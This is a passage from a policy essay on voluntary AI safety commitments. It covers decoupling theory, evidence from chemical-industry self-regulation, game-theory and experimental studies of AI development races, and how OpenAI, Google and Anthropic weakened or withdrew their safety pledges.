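These scores measure public evidence of compliance, which may differ a lot from compliance itself. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. A company with excellent security might score zero on model weights because it doesn't want to help thieves by describing its defences. Scores can also be too high, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even where the company was doing something else that worked against it. For example, Meta got the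 point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

The scores also can't show whether the pledge changed what companies did. OpenAI might have met 25 of the 30 indicators without signing. To find out, a researcher would need to know what each company was doing before July 2023 and how similar companies that didn't sign behaved afterwards.

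Wang and colleagues suggest that signers should report publicly, six months after making a commitment, on what they have done to meet it. For the Accord, that report would be due at the end of March 2027. The deadlines announced in December do not include one.

### When policy and practice come apart

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) why an organisation might adopt a policy and then hardly follow it. Organisations need the approval of governments, investors and the public, and they gain it by having the offices and procedures expected of a respectable organisation. Some of these procedures get in the way of daily work or conflict with each other. The organisation can't easily give them up, so it keeps them on paper and lets its staff carry on much as before, a practice Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

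Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. A company's policy staff may sincerely write a promise that its engineers consider impractical or never hear about. Meyer and Rowan expected such organisations to keep their goals vague, avoid close inspection and rely on people assuming that their colleagues act in good faith. The commitments of 2023 had vague terms and no inspector, which made decoupling easy but doesn't prove it happened. A score of zero from Wang and colleagues could mean that a company ignored its promise, or that it kept the promise and said nothing.

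### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Researchers have better evidence about the chemical industry, because American factories must report their emissions of toxic chemicals whether or not they have signed anything. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and chemical companies faced public distrust and possible stricter laws. At the end of the 1980s their American trade association launched a program called Responsible Care, which required all members to adopt codes of practice on pollution and safety. At first members assessed their own progress, and the association didn't punish those that fell behind.

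Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared emissions from about 3,600 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. Members tended to pollute more than other companies in the same line of business. Emissions fell across the industry, but members improved no faster than non-members, and some of the evidence suggests they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted heavily may have had the most to gain from the programme's reputation, and without penalties they could benefit from it while doing little in return.

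A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, covering 1988 to 2001, also found that the programme had failed to cut pollution. It estimated that members' plants emitted about 16 percent more than comparable plants, adjusted for the toxicity of each chemical. But the same researchers found that members had roughly two-thirds fewer accidents. Companies seem to have kept the part of the pledge that served their own interests, since an explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution.

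If AI companies behave similarly, their low scores for protecting model weights may be misleading. A developer whose weights are stolen loses an asset that was very expensive to build, so it has its own reasons to guard them and probably does more than it discloses. Companies have less reason to keep promises that mainly protect other people, such as to test for every listed danger before release.

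In the 2000s the trade association tightened the programme by requiring members to have independent auditors certify their management systems and by publishing figures on members' performance. But a company can have a certified, working system for managing pollution without polluting less, and the studies by King and Lenox and by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger end too early to show whether certification cut emissions. The Accord's auditors will likewise check controls rather than results. To study the results, researchers would need data from both signers and non-signers equivalent to the factories' emissions reports, such as the number of times each company's models broke into other systems.

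## Why rivals in a race hold back from costly commitments

A developer that hires an auditor gives its rivals little advantage, but one that slows down may lose its lead. Theorists have built simplified games to work out when a company would promise to hold back, whether it would keep the promise, and how its rivals would respond. Real companies are far more complicated than the players in these games, but the games make it easier to see the conditions under which such promises would spread.

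### The race game

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two developers. In each round, a safe developer pays a cost c for precautions and moves one step. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves s steps, where s is greater than 1. The two developers share a small market benefit b every round in proportion to their speeds. The first to complete W steps wins a large prize B, which they split if they finish together. With probability p, a developer that skips precautions throughout suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned.

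The table gives a developer's average payoff per round, calculated with values from the paper's simulations (c = 1, b = 4, s = 1.5, B = 10,000 and W = 100).

| Developer and rival | Developer's average payoff | If p = 0.5 | If p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, against safe | B/(2W) + b/2 − c | 51 | 51 |
| Safe, against unsafe | b/(s + 1) − c | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe, against safe | (1 − p)(sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) | 76.2 | 45.7 |
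| Unsafe, against unsafe | (1 − p)(sB/(2W) + b/2) | 38.5 | 23.1 |

At a 50 percent risk of disaster, two safe developers earn 51 each and two unsafe ones earn 38.5 each, so both would be better off if both were safe. But each earns more by being unsafe, whatever the other does. Against a safe rival, it earns 76.2 by being unsafe and 51 by being safe. Against an unsafe rival, it earns 38.5 by being unsafe and only 0.6 by being safe, because a developer that is safe alone never wins the prize.

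Han and colleagues then simulate a population of 100 developers. From time to time, a developer compares its earnings with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)). Here d is how much more the other earns, and β is how strongly developers respond to the difference. With β at 1, a developer has a 50 percent chance of copying another that earns the same, and a 95 percent chance of copying one that earns 3 more per round. Occasionally, a developer tries a strategy at random. In a large population, this process favours the strategy that earns more against an opponent who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

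In a short race, b and c are so small compared with the prize that they can be ignored. Two safe developers then earn B/(2W) each and two unsafe ones earn (1 − p)sB/(2W) each, so the pair does better by being safe when p, the risk of disaster, is greater than 1 − 1/s. Against an even mix of opponents, though, an unsafe developer earns 3s(1 − p) times as much as a safe one, so safety spreads only when p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s). Between these two values, developers would all gain from being safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads as they copy one another. With s at 1.5, this happens when p is between about 33 and 78 percent.

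In the model, unsafe development is better for everyone when the risk of disaster is below 33 percent. This is because the model assumes that a disaster wipes out the unsafe developer's earnings and harms nobody else. If a disaster could also kill people outside the race, safety would be worthwhile at much lower risks, but developers would have no more reason than before to choose it.

In many repeated games, players come to cooperate by copying each other's last move, so that a player who cheats can expect retaliation. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) found that adding such a strategy did not make the race safer, probably because retaliation can't undo a head start. The copier plays safe in the first round, falls half a step behind an unsafe rival, and then moves at the same speed without ever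 catching up.

### Penalties for those who sign and cheat

In the 2020 paper's model, safe developers could also slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, though this slowed them down too. Such punishment could make the race safer. But when it slowed the rival a lot and the punisher only a little, it also discouraged risk-taking at low levels of risk, where risk-taking is beneficial in the model. A regulator would have to know how dangerous a technology was before deciding whom to punish.

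In their 2021 paper, Han and colleagues modelled a race in which only developers who had promised to be safe could be punished. Before the race, each of two developers decides whether to sign a commitment, which takes effect only if both sign. The model has five competing strategies.

| Strategy | Signs? | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing signer | Yes | Safe if the rival also signs, otherwise unsafe; punishes a signer who cheats |
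| Lenient signer | Yes | The same, but never punishes |
| Cheat | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Safe non-signer | No | Always safe |
| Unsafe non-signer | No | Always unsafe, with no penalty |

When the risk of disaster was low, developers who acted unsafely and did not sign took over. Signers who punished took over at moderate risks, in the lower part of the range where developers would gain from safety but don't achieve it on their own. At higher risks, most developers acted safely without signing.

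Punishing signers do well because they act safely only with a partner who has made the same promise. At a 50 percent risk, two of them earn 51 each, minus a small deduction for making the commitment. When one meets an unsafe non-signer, the commitment doesn't take effect, both act unsafely, and each earns 38.5. The non-signer therefore gains no lead by refusing to sign, and it never earns the 51 that two signers do.

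Without penalties, cheats would ruin this arrangement. A cheat who signs with an honest partner gets a payoff of 76.2 and leaves the partner with 0.6, so other developers start copying the cheat. In the simulations, punishment slows a cheat from 1.5 steps a round to 0.5. If punishing slows the partner by 0.3 steps a round, the partner still moves at 0.7 and wins the race. If it slows the partner by a full step, the partner stops and the cheat reaches the finish. Han and colleagues found that some cheats survive when punishment is this inefficient.

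Lenient signers cause a subtler problem, because they benefit from punishment while leaving the burden of it to others. An outside institution could do the punishing. When Han and colleagues tried this, the results were similar, though weaker at moderate risks if the penalty was only 0.5. A penalty of that size slows a cheat to the speed of a safe developer, so the cheat can at best tie the race.

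*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares a race with no penalties, one with penalties for everyone who is unsafe, and one with penalties only for signers who cheat. Penalizing only signers made development much safer when risks were moderate, without discouraging risk-taking when they were low. This advantage over universal penalties depends on outsiders bearing none of the harm. If they do, exempting non-signers looks much less attractive. Either way, a commitment that signers can break without penalty won't last where cheating gives them an advantage. The White House accord sets no penalties, so customers, the press or rivals would have to impose any.

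### Could a few influential developers shift the rest?

In the race game, every developer is equally likely to meet and copy every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead models up to about a thousand developers on networks, where each competes with and copies only those it is linked to. On a grid where every developer had four neighbours, safety did hardly any better than in the original game. On a scale-free network, where most developers have a few links and a few hubs have very many, safe development survived over a much wider range of risks.

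A hub takes part in many races and adds up its earnings from all of them, so it looks successful and its neighbours copy it. Being copied raises a safe hub's earnings and lowers an unsafe hub's. In the earlier example, a safe hub earns 0.6 in each race while its neighbours are unsafe, and 51 once they have copied it. An unsafe hub earns 76.2 in each race while its neighbours are safe, and 38.5 once they have copied it.

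Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some developers permanently safe, beginning with the best connected, or hubs. In a short race with a 50 percent risk of disaster, safety rose sharply as they converted the hubs, then more slowly, then levelled off. In a much longer race, one permanently safe developer in a thousand usually converted all the others if it was the largest hub. But most of the benefit of hubs disappears if each developer's earnings are divided by its number of links, which might be appropriate if each additional market is expensive to serve.

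Nobody knows what the real network looks like, as Cimpeanu and colleagues acknowledge. The handful of frontier developers compete for much the same customers and staff, so they are closer to a network where everyone is linked to everyone else, with no hubs. The model may suit the wider industry better, since many smaller companies watch the same few leaders. Even there, neighbours copy a hub because it visibly earns more than they do, and a company that pauses may earn less for some time. The spread of safety frameworks suggests that the leaders' example has limited influence, since later companies mostly left out the best provisions.

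### What people did when they played the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of the game for money. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, since many of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. Participants played in random pairs, each acting as a company racing the other.

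As in the theoretical example, a safe choice moved a player 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. The small payoffs in each round also matched that example. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player in front won 100 units, worth £2, but could then lose everything. The probability of that loss was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

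| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices after round one | Expected earnings if both players are always unsafe for nine rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 61 units |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 27 units |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 7 units |

Two players who always made the safe choice would each earn 59 units over nine rounds. When the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, pairs therefore had a lot to gain if both players chose safely, yet more than half of their choices were unsafe.

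Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before collecting data that people would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, and that their taste for gambling would help explain their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The difference between 60 and 90 percent was negligible, at 0.03 standard deviations. The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, was less safe than the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. But they ran the groups at different times, and South Africans made up 69 percent of this group, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. After adjustment for nationality and other characteristics, the groups no longer differ significantly.

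When the maximum risk is 90 percent, a participant facing someone who is always safe can win by being unsafe in just one round out of nine. This carries only a 10 percent risk of losing everything and earns about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. Participants had a low-risk way to edge ahead that developers in the theoretical game lack, because those developers are either safe or unsafe for the whole race. This may partly explain why raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made so little difference.

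People's choices were more closely related to what their rival had just done. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their predictions had failed, and it is weaker in the analysis they had planned, which allows for some pairs being more prone to unsafe play than others. For a player who had just been safe, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by 1.3 in the planned analysis (p = 0.057) and by 1.9 in the later one. Because players were paired at random, the pattern can't be explained by like-minded people seeking each other out, a problem that complicates studies of open letters. But early moves can influence the rest of a race, so it is hard to separate a reaction to the last move from a reaction to all the earlier ones.

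The paper offers even less evidence for the claim in its title. When both players had just made safe choices, being one more step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048), but the effect was not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

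Every participant was in a race, so the experiment can't show whether people would have acted more safely without a competitor. The stakes were a few pounds, and only winners bore any risk. Companies also have boards, lawyers and reputations to consider. Still, people were also more likely to act safely after a rival had, so the link between rivals' moves would help safety as well as harm it. If the link reflects real influence, one company's restraint could make others more likely to show restraint, at least where they can see it clearly.

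### One lab's restraint compared with a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. Gan's model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three would have earned, so a careless rival can harm even a careful lab. Slowing down gives safety research more time to make later models less dangerous.

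A lab that waits another month reduces only its own third of the total danger. The delay also lowers the value of its future earnings by 0.25 percent and makes its rivals more likely to win the market. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5. If a rule makes every lab wait the month, the delay reduces all of the danger and gives no lab a lead.

Let V be the reduction in total danger if all the labs wait another month. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk of catastrophe over time. With N labs, a discount rate r, a contest in which κ measures how much a head start helps, and a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value, a racing lab waits only if

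V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Under a common rule, waiting is worthwhile if V ≥ r. With Gan's numbers, waiting must reduce the hazard by about 8.3 percentage points a month to be worthwhile for the racing lab, but by only 0.25 points for the labs acting together.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
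| One lab slows down and the others respond | 0.06% at one lab, 35% at the others | About 20 months for the others | 57% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If one of three similar labs almost stops its capability research, the probability of catastrophe falls by only 27 percent as much as it would if all three did the same. Most of that reduction comes from removing the lab's own contribution to the danger. If its rivals carried on as before, the probability would fall from 75 to 61 percent. The rivals also slow down in response, but this lowers it by only another 4 points. With a smaller prize, they might not slow down at all. When one lab slows down slightly, the others speed up if the prize is worth less than three times what each lab would have without winning it.

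The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of labs are inputs to the model, which Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed the size of the prize, the discount rate, and that racing labs use half of their computing power for capability research, then set the strength of the contest so that they would choose to do so. The 69 months is a result, but it depends on all of these choices and on computing power doubling every six months. At that rate, the labs would have almost 3,000 times their initial computing power after 69 months, so they could finish while using only 0.06 percent of it for capability research.

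Different inputs change the size of the effect more than its direction. If the risk from a full-speed race is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent. To accept a month's delay, a racing lab then needs a reduction in danger about 7 times as large as the labs would need if they decided together, down from 33 times. The calibration fails below a risk of about 12 percent, because labs would then spend more than half of their computing power on capability research even without a prize for speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, though those estimates don't assume a full-speed race.

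The chance of catastrophe in the model also depends on the number of labs. With everything else unchanged, it is 53 percent with two labs instead of three, and 81 percent with four. In principle, labs could also remove the incentive to race by publishing every discovery immediately, since none could then get ahead. But Gan points out that real releases come late, leave out some research and also help foreign rivals.

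Gan applies the model to the White House accord and concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab can still choose its own pace. It could still make the race less dangerous if its audits led companies to do more safety work. In the model, if all three labs raised the share of computing power they use for safety from 5 to 25 percent, they would also race harder, using the other 75 percent for capability research. The probability of catastrophe would still fall to about 54 percent, slightly lower than if one lab almost stopped. But the accord doesn't require any particular amount of safety work, and the model doesn't cover how well auditors or board committees would do their jobs.

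### Promises that bind only if others join

A company that fears being left behind can make a conditional commitment, promising to hold back only if its rivals do too. Under an assurance contract, such promises take effect once enough parties have made them, much as some crowdfunding sites charge backers only if a project reaches its target. The punishing signers in the race game also make a conditional commitment, because their promise lapses if the other developer refuses to sign.

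Suppose a developer in that game faces a 50 percent risk of disaster and promises to be safe whatever its rival does. It earns 51 if the rival matches the promise and 0.6 if not, compared with 38.5 if both stay unsafe. The promise raises its average payoff only if the chance of a match is above about 75 percent. With a conditional promise, the developer earns 51 if the rival joins and 38.5 if it doesn't. Even a small chance that the rival will join makes the offer worthwhile, provided that making it lowers the developer's payoff very little.

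Companies will sign a conditional promise, but they can still gain by secretly breaking it. Once the contract is in force, a developer that cheats undetected earns 76.2 instead of 51. If inspectors catch cheats with probability q and a cheat who is caught loses F, complying is the better choice only if qF is greater than 25.2. With an even chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed 50.4, and with a 10 percent chance it has to exceed 252. Better inspection allows a milder penalty, which companies are more likely to accept. In related models that Han describes, people who propose commitments can drive out cheats by demanding enough compensation for a broken promise, but they too have to detect the breach.

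Verification matters even if nobody wants to cheat, because an inspector could assure each developer that the other is being safe. At a 70 percent risk of disaster, a developer facing a safe rival earns 51 by being safe and 45.7 by being unsafe, so two developers who trusted each other would have no reason to break their agreement. But if the rival is secretly unsafe, a safe developer earns 0.6, when it could have earned 23.1 by being unsafe too. A developer should therefore stay safe only if it is at least 81 percent sure that its rival is safe.

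Inspectors also have to work quickly, because a company that cheats keeps its lead after it stops cheating. If they discover after ten rounds that one developer has been moving 1.5 steps per round while the other kept to 1, the cheater is five steps ahead. Going back to an open race would let the cheater win. A better contract would make the cheater stop until its partner caught up, which would take the partner a little over three rounds at full speed.

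In a real race, outsiders can see when a company releases a model but not necessarily when it trains one or uses it in its own research. Gan notes that a lab can still improve its odds by advancing in secret when all the others comply, and cites a model by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. An assessor checking a promise about pace would need to see how a company uses its computing power as well as which products it sells. An embedded evaluator could do that if the company's terms of access allowed it.

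The parties also have to decide how many must join before the contract takes effect. If every frontier developer has to sign, any one of them can block it, but if four out of six are enough, the other two can race ahead. A company may even offer to slow down if all its rivals do, because it expects one of them to refuse. The offer would be more convincing if the company named a realistic number of rivals that had to join, said who would check them, and let the checks begin at its own laboratory before the others had signed.

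## How companies weaken or withdraw costly commitments

A company can change a safety policy it wrote itself, so it seldom has to break a promise outright. It can delete the promise, define its terms more loosely, or add a clause that releases the company when rivals are less careful. It can also miss a deadline and say nothing.

### Four ways a commitment shrinks

| Change | Example | Old text | New text | Company's reason |
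|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Google's AI principles, February 2025 | Google would not build "weapons or other technologies" mainly meant to injure people | Google will follow "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" | Global competition, which democracies should lead |
| Looser definition | Anthropic's security standard, May 2025 | Need not stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Need not stop any "sophisticated insiders" or "state-compromised insiders" | Few employees could steal a model, and the main dangers don't depend on theft |
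| Clause about rivals | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | OpenAI would release only models with a risk score of "medium" or below after safeguards | If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" | A rival's release could limit what OpenAI's own safeguards achieve |
| Silence about a deadline | xAI's draft safety framework, February 2025 | xAI would publish an update "within three months" | Nothing in May; a final version in August | None at the time |

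A loosened definition is harder to notice than a deletion when comparing two versions of a policy, because the safeguard keeps its name. Anthropic disclosed one such change in a changelog, reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The change took effect on 14 May 2025, about a week before the company first had to meet the affected standard.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewriting of Anthropic's policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that staff had disagreed about what the standard required. He writes that some thought even technical employees with authorised access to a model's weights should be unable to steal them, a requirement he considers unrealistic in the time available. The edit may therefore have settled a real ambiguity, but it did so in favour of the less demanding reading, just before the company had to comply.

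A company can also drop a deadline openly. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. In March 2025 it announced that it was dropping this commitment, saying the rule added "unnecessary complexity". Unlike xAI, Anthropic gave a reason that outsiders could dispute.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI made an unusually demanding promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI made the promise because it feared that the last stage of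 AGI development would become a race without time for precautions.

The promise was useful to OpenAI long before keeping it could require any sacrifice. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists it, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure that aligns the company's incentives with a good outcome.

OpenAI kept a lot of discretion, since it would decide whether a rival was both ahead and careful enough to deserve help. It would never have to step aside while it thought it was in the lead, and if it fell behind, it could still judge the leader careless and keep competing.

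On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that leave out this promise. Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside for a safer project. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* calls this a "180-degree shift" and says the new text implies that OpenAI will put staying competitive first if it has to. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission*, the principles emphasize prosperity and who shares in it more than the charter did.

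OpenAI doesn't seem to have explained the omission. The closest thing to a reason is a post Sam Altman wrote earlier that month, in which he compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things. He proposed sharing the technology broadly so that no one has the ring. Someone who believes that has little reason to help one rival finish first, even a careful one.

The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, with the promise intact. The company has apparently not said whether the promise still binds it. If someone quotes the charter to hold OpenAI to the promise, the company can point to a newer page in response.

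OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from the mission statement it files with the US tax authorities. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, links the removal to the company's restructuring into a for-profit business, and Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, dates it to the 2024 version. The shorter statement promises to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", a phrase the charter had already used in 2018 alongside its safety promises. The deletion is therefore weaker evidence of a policy change than the omission of the promise to step aside.

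### Google's weapons pledge

Google adopted its AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles included a list of applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, said that countries were competing for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law. Many weapons comply with international law, so the new principles permit a lot that the list ruled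 out.

Google DeepMind had also signed the Future of Life Institute's 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which Google did not mention in its announcement. Part of the company is still bound, at least on paper, by this narrower promise to an outside body. Joint pledges may be a little harder to drop than a company's own principles, because editing a web page doesn't remove the company's signature from a list kept by someone else.

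### Clauses that depend on rivals

A promise that lapses when rivals behave badly protects a careful company from falling behind, as the theory of conditional commitments predicts. METR had recommended such a clause in 2023, before the race sped up, in the proposal for safety frameworks that Karnofsky helped to develop.

| Text | When the developer may relax | What it should then do |
|---|---|---|
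| METR's proposal, 2023 | Other developers pose unacceptable risks and every other remedy has failed | Tell staff, its board and the authorities that its own work is no longer safe |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
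| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | Nothing specified in the clause |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Announce the change, check that it adds little risk, and stay more protective than the rival |

Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of these measures "may depend on" whether others adopt similar ones. It argued that some safeguards do society little good unless every developer with comparable models uses them. It published this the same day Google dropped the weapons pledge.

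Anthropic's clause on relaxing its safeguards changed the most. In 2023 the company could relax them only to help avert an imminent catastrophe, but from October 2024 it could do so if a rival's safeguards were weaker. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that this clause, though it was in a footnote, made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle.

Suppose two companies with such clauses each require ten safeguards, and a third company releases a dangerous model with only three. If the first two promise only to stay more protective than the third, each may drop to four, even though neither gave the other a reason to.

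### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy was a system of AI Safety Levels, in which more capable models required stricter safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capabilities outpaced the safety measures. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a policy that separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

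Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in its announcement. It said that tests were too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so crossing one would not persuade governments or rivals to act. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

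Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME, as Futurism reported, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against helping novices make biological or chemical weapons. It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, and to list safety goals and grade itself on them. It still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and this delay lasts until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they are safe, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs.

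Neither promise applies if several companies are at a similar stage of AI development and one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. If four such competitors each had an independent 80 percent chance of being careful, there would be only a 41 percent chance that all four were careful.

Williams and Freund also describe how Anthropic's starting point has changed. It used to start with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were lax, but now it starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals are careful. If Anthropic always knew how careful its rivals were, the two rules might lead to much the same conduct. But Anthropic admits that it often won't know, and in those cases the new rule leaves the weaker safeguards in place when the old one would have kept the strict ones.

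thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that the 2024 clause allowed Anthropic to relax only after a rival had passed a threshold or was about to. Anthropic may now be the first to cross one.

Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four times since February, strengthening some commitments and weakening others. In the 8 July version, it says it "would strongly consider pausing" even where no rule requires it. In April, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports. But in July, it narrowed the group of employees who must receive the fully unredacted reports from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people, citing the need to protect sensitive information as the company grows.

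The July version also narrows the threshold for automated research. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools only made up for a slowdown elsewhere and kept progress at its usual pace, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without them. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may continue without accelerating.

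### Does one withdrawal license the next?

One company's withdrawal could encourage others to follow. Rivals would see that a competitor no longer intends to hold back, which would make their own restraint look like a greater disadvantage. The second company to drop a promise may also attract less criticism than the first.

| Date | Change | What the company said about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic widens its clause about rivals | If a rival had weaker safeguards, Anthropic would add little risk |
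| 4 February 2025 | Google drops its weapons pledge | Countries are competing for leadership |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind makes its safeguards depend on others | Some safeguards need wide adoption to work |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI adds a clause about rivals | A careless release could raise the risk for everyone |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | If one company paused, the least careful would set the pace |
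| 26 April 2026 | OpenAI leaves its promise to step aside out of its principles | No explanation of the omission known |

In explaining these changes, the companies mention rivals' speed or safeguards, but none cites another company's withdrawal. That is weak evidence against imitation, since a company has little to gain by admitting that it followed a competitor. The dates don't help much either, because three companies made these changes within about 18 months, so each change was bound to come soon after another.

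The clauses about rivals are similar enough to suggest a common source, which may be METR's proposal. METR had recommended that developers be explicit about the danger if they used such a clause. Anthropic promised in 2024 that if it used its clause, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own systems. OpenAI promised in 2025 that in the same situation it would announce that it was adjusting its requirements.

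Google's change is a better candidate for licensing because rivals had already loosened their rules on military use, so Google stood out less than it would have by going first. OpenAI had removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and that November Meta had opened its Llama models to American defence agencies.

Anthropic's withdrawal is the easiest to imagine influencing others, because many companies had modelled their frameworks on its policy. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs without adding anything in return. Karnofsky wanted the change to spread, though he hoped that companies would copy the risk reports as well. By mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute had found that four developers had weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Some of that weakening came before Anthropic's decision in February, so the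 decision can't have caused all of it.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. An excuse can thus spread between companies even if they withdraw their commitments independently.

### Politics, money and promises made too early

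Donald Trump's return to office probably made it less risky for companies to withdraw commitments, but it can't have started the withdrawals. OpenAI had lifted its military ban, and Anthropic had widened its clause about rivals, before he was elected. Google's announcement came two weeks after he took office, and Anthropic blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" for part of its decision. But Karnofsky denies that a sudden loss of hope for regulation prompted the 2026 rewrite, saying that the poor prospects were not recent news.

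Rising commercial stakes could explain why companies weaken their commitments, but this is hard to test because the stakes rose throughout the period. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, argues that competition can reduce ethics teams' influence while their offices and principles remain in place, because faster release cycles leave less time for review and nobody has the power to stop a launch. His comparison of four companies was not designed to establish causes. Eleven days after selling shares to the public, Anthropic delayed training its next model, even though its commercial stakes had never been higher.

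For Anthropic, the best explanation is that it made promises before it knew what keeping them would require. In 2023 it left the safeguards for its highest levels largely undefined. By 2026 its leaders thought models might well reach those levels within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready except by pausing, perhaps for years. The company kept the safeguards that had proved manageable and dropped the promise that had not. A change in politics alone would not explain why it treated them differently, though commercial pressure would make the harder promise even less attractive.

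Google, by contrast, knew from the start that its pledge would mean giving up military work. It had decided in 2018 not to renew its Project Maven contract. A growing defence market and a friendlier government explain its reversal better than a misjudgment of how much work it would lose.

### Is it better to revise a promise openly?

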